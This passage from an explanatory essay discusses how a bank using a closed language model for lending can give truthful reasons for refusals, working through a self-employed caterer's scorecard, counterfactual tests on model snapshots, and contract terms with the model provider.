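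The difficult requirement for closed models is giving the reasons for a decision. Debevoise acknowledges that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires those reasons, and that a language model's own account of them is almost certainly inaccurate. Debevoise's example of an acceptable system is a résumé scorer that can name the two factors that weighed most heavily, but it is disputed whether a closed model can do that truthfully. A bank can document the process and the data completely and still not know the main reason an applicant was refused credit.

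Another objection is that a person can be questioned and held to account. A manager can show the loan officer a page she missed and ask whether it would have changed her decision. A court can require her to testify, and her employer can retrain or dismiss her. A model can also be questioned, but its answer is newly generated text, and there is no penalty for the model if the answer is false.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often give plausible causes for their behaviour instead of the real ones. Controlled tests can supply some of the information that a model's own explanations cannot reliably give. These tests do not determine who is responsible for the decision, so the bank must name a person who has the authority to reverse it and is accountable for it.

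### A refused loan

Suppose the bank lends in both the EU and the United States, and a self-employed caterer applies for a loan with 60 pages of tax returns and bank statements. A closed model summarises the documents and marks the income as stable or unstable. A scorecard then starts at 100 points and deducts 20 because debt payments take up 46% of the caterer's income, 10 for two late payments, and 15 because the summary calls the income unstable. The total is 55, below the pass mark of 70. An employee who has read only the summary signs the refusal.

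The scorecard makes it easy to work out which reasons mattered most. Without the deduction for debt, the score would have been 75, and without the deduction for unstable income, it would have been exactly 70. Either score would have passed. Without the deduction for late payments, the score would have been only 65.

| What the bank might tell the caterer | Can it do so truthfully? |
|---|---|
| "Your debt payments are high compared with your income" | Yes, if the figures are right. The scorecard deducted 20 points |
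| "You made two late payments" | Yes, but this alone did not decide the result |
| "We assessed your income as unstable" | Yes, this was a reason. The assessment itself may be wrong |
| "We assessed it as unstable because your deposits fell" | Only if tests support it |
| "We took all your documents into account" | No. The model received them, but may have ignored some |
| "Your nationality did not affect the decision" | No. Nothing in this file shows that |

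The first three statements could go into a US refusal notice. Suppose the caterer replies that half of its customers pay into a second account, whose bank statements are on pages 41 to 48. The summary left them out, and the combined income is stable. The bank did refuse the loan because of "unstable income", but that description of the caterer was wrong. With the correct fact, the score is 70 and the loan passes. The bank should therefore have a person check any decisive fact against the documents before it sends a refusal. This takes less time if the model has to cite the pages it relied on, though someone still has to look for pages it missed.

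The bank can also test the fourth statement. It sends the original documents to the same snapshot 20 times, and the model marks the income as unstable 18 times. The bank then edits the first account's statements so that deposits stay level, changes nothing else, and the model marks the income as unstable only twice. The bank can then truthfully tell the caterer that the fall in deposits led its system to treat the income as unstable. This resembles the explanation the Court of Justice suggested, because it shows how different data would have changed the result. If the provider has retired the snapshot, the bank can still report the scorecard's deductions but can't run this test on the model that read the documents.

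The fifth and sixth statements are harder. Paired tests on many applications could show that nationality rarely or never changes the summary, but they could not prove that it had no effect on the caterer's summary. The bank should therefore describe the tests to the caterer instead of giving a guarantee.

The bank would be in a much worse position if it had asked the model whether to grant the loan and the employee had simply agreed. It would then have only the model's stated reasons instead of a list of deductions. It could test one factor at a time, but might never think to test the one that mattered most. If it could not identify the principal reasons, it could not send the notice that US law requires. A bank using a closed model can therefore meet the duty to give reasons much more easily when the model supplies facts that people can check and the decision follows a readable rule.

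### Contract terms

A bank can give the caterer better answers if its contract with the provider anticipates these questions. The most useful terms are:

| Term | What the bank should ask for | What it allows the bank to do |
|---|---|---|
| Version notice | Dated versions, and written notice before the provider changes the weights, filters or default instructions | Test a change before customers are affected |
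| Old versions | Access to each snapshot for as long as customers can dispute its decisions | Repeat a disputed case |
| Logs | The version, route and any filter action, returned with every response | Find which component caused an error |
| Audit rights | Permission to test for errors and bias, and to show regulators the results | Avoid a dispute over clauses that restrict benchmarking |
| Help with authorities | A promise to give confidential information directly to a court or regulator | Answer a demand for details the bank does not have |
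| Fault reports | Prompt notice of serving faults, with dates and affected requests | Find the customers whose cases need another look |
| Liability | A limit that reflects the possible harm to customers | Recover some of the cost of putting errors right |

From 2 December 2027, EU law will require the company responsible for a high-risk lending system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the responsible company needs to comply. Either could be fined for failing to do so. But a company that has clearly stated that its AI system must not be turned into a high-risk one has no duty to help a customer who does so anyway. The bank should look for such a statement before it builds a lending system.

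Elsewhere, the terms depend on bargaining power. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, describes contracts that cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, while regulators hold the bank responsible. A small bank may have to accept such a cap. Getting a right to inspect the weights in exchange would probably not help much, since the bank could not find the reason for the caterer's refusal by reading them.

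Access to old versions may be the hardest term to get, because keeping a retired model running costs the provider money. US lenders must generally keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months, which may be longer than the snapshot remains available. The bank should therefore store the full input, the output and the version name for every decision, and run its tests on a refusal before the snapshot is withdrawn.
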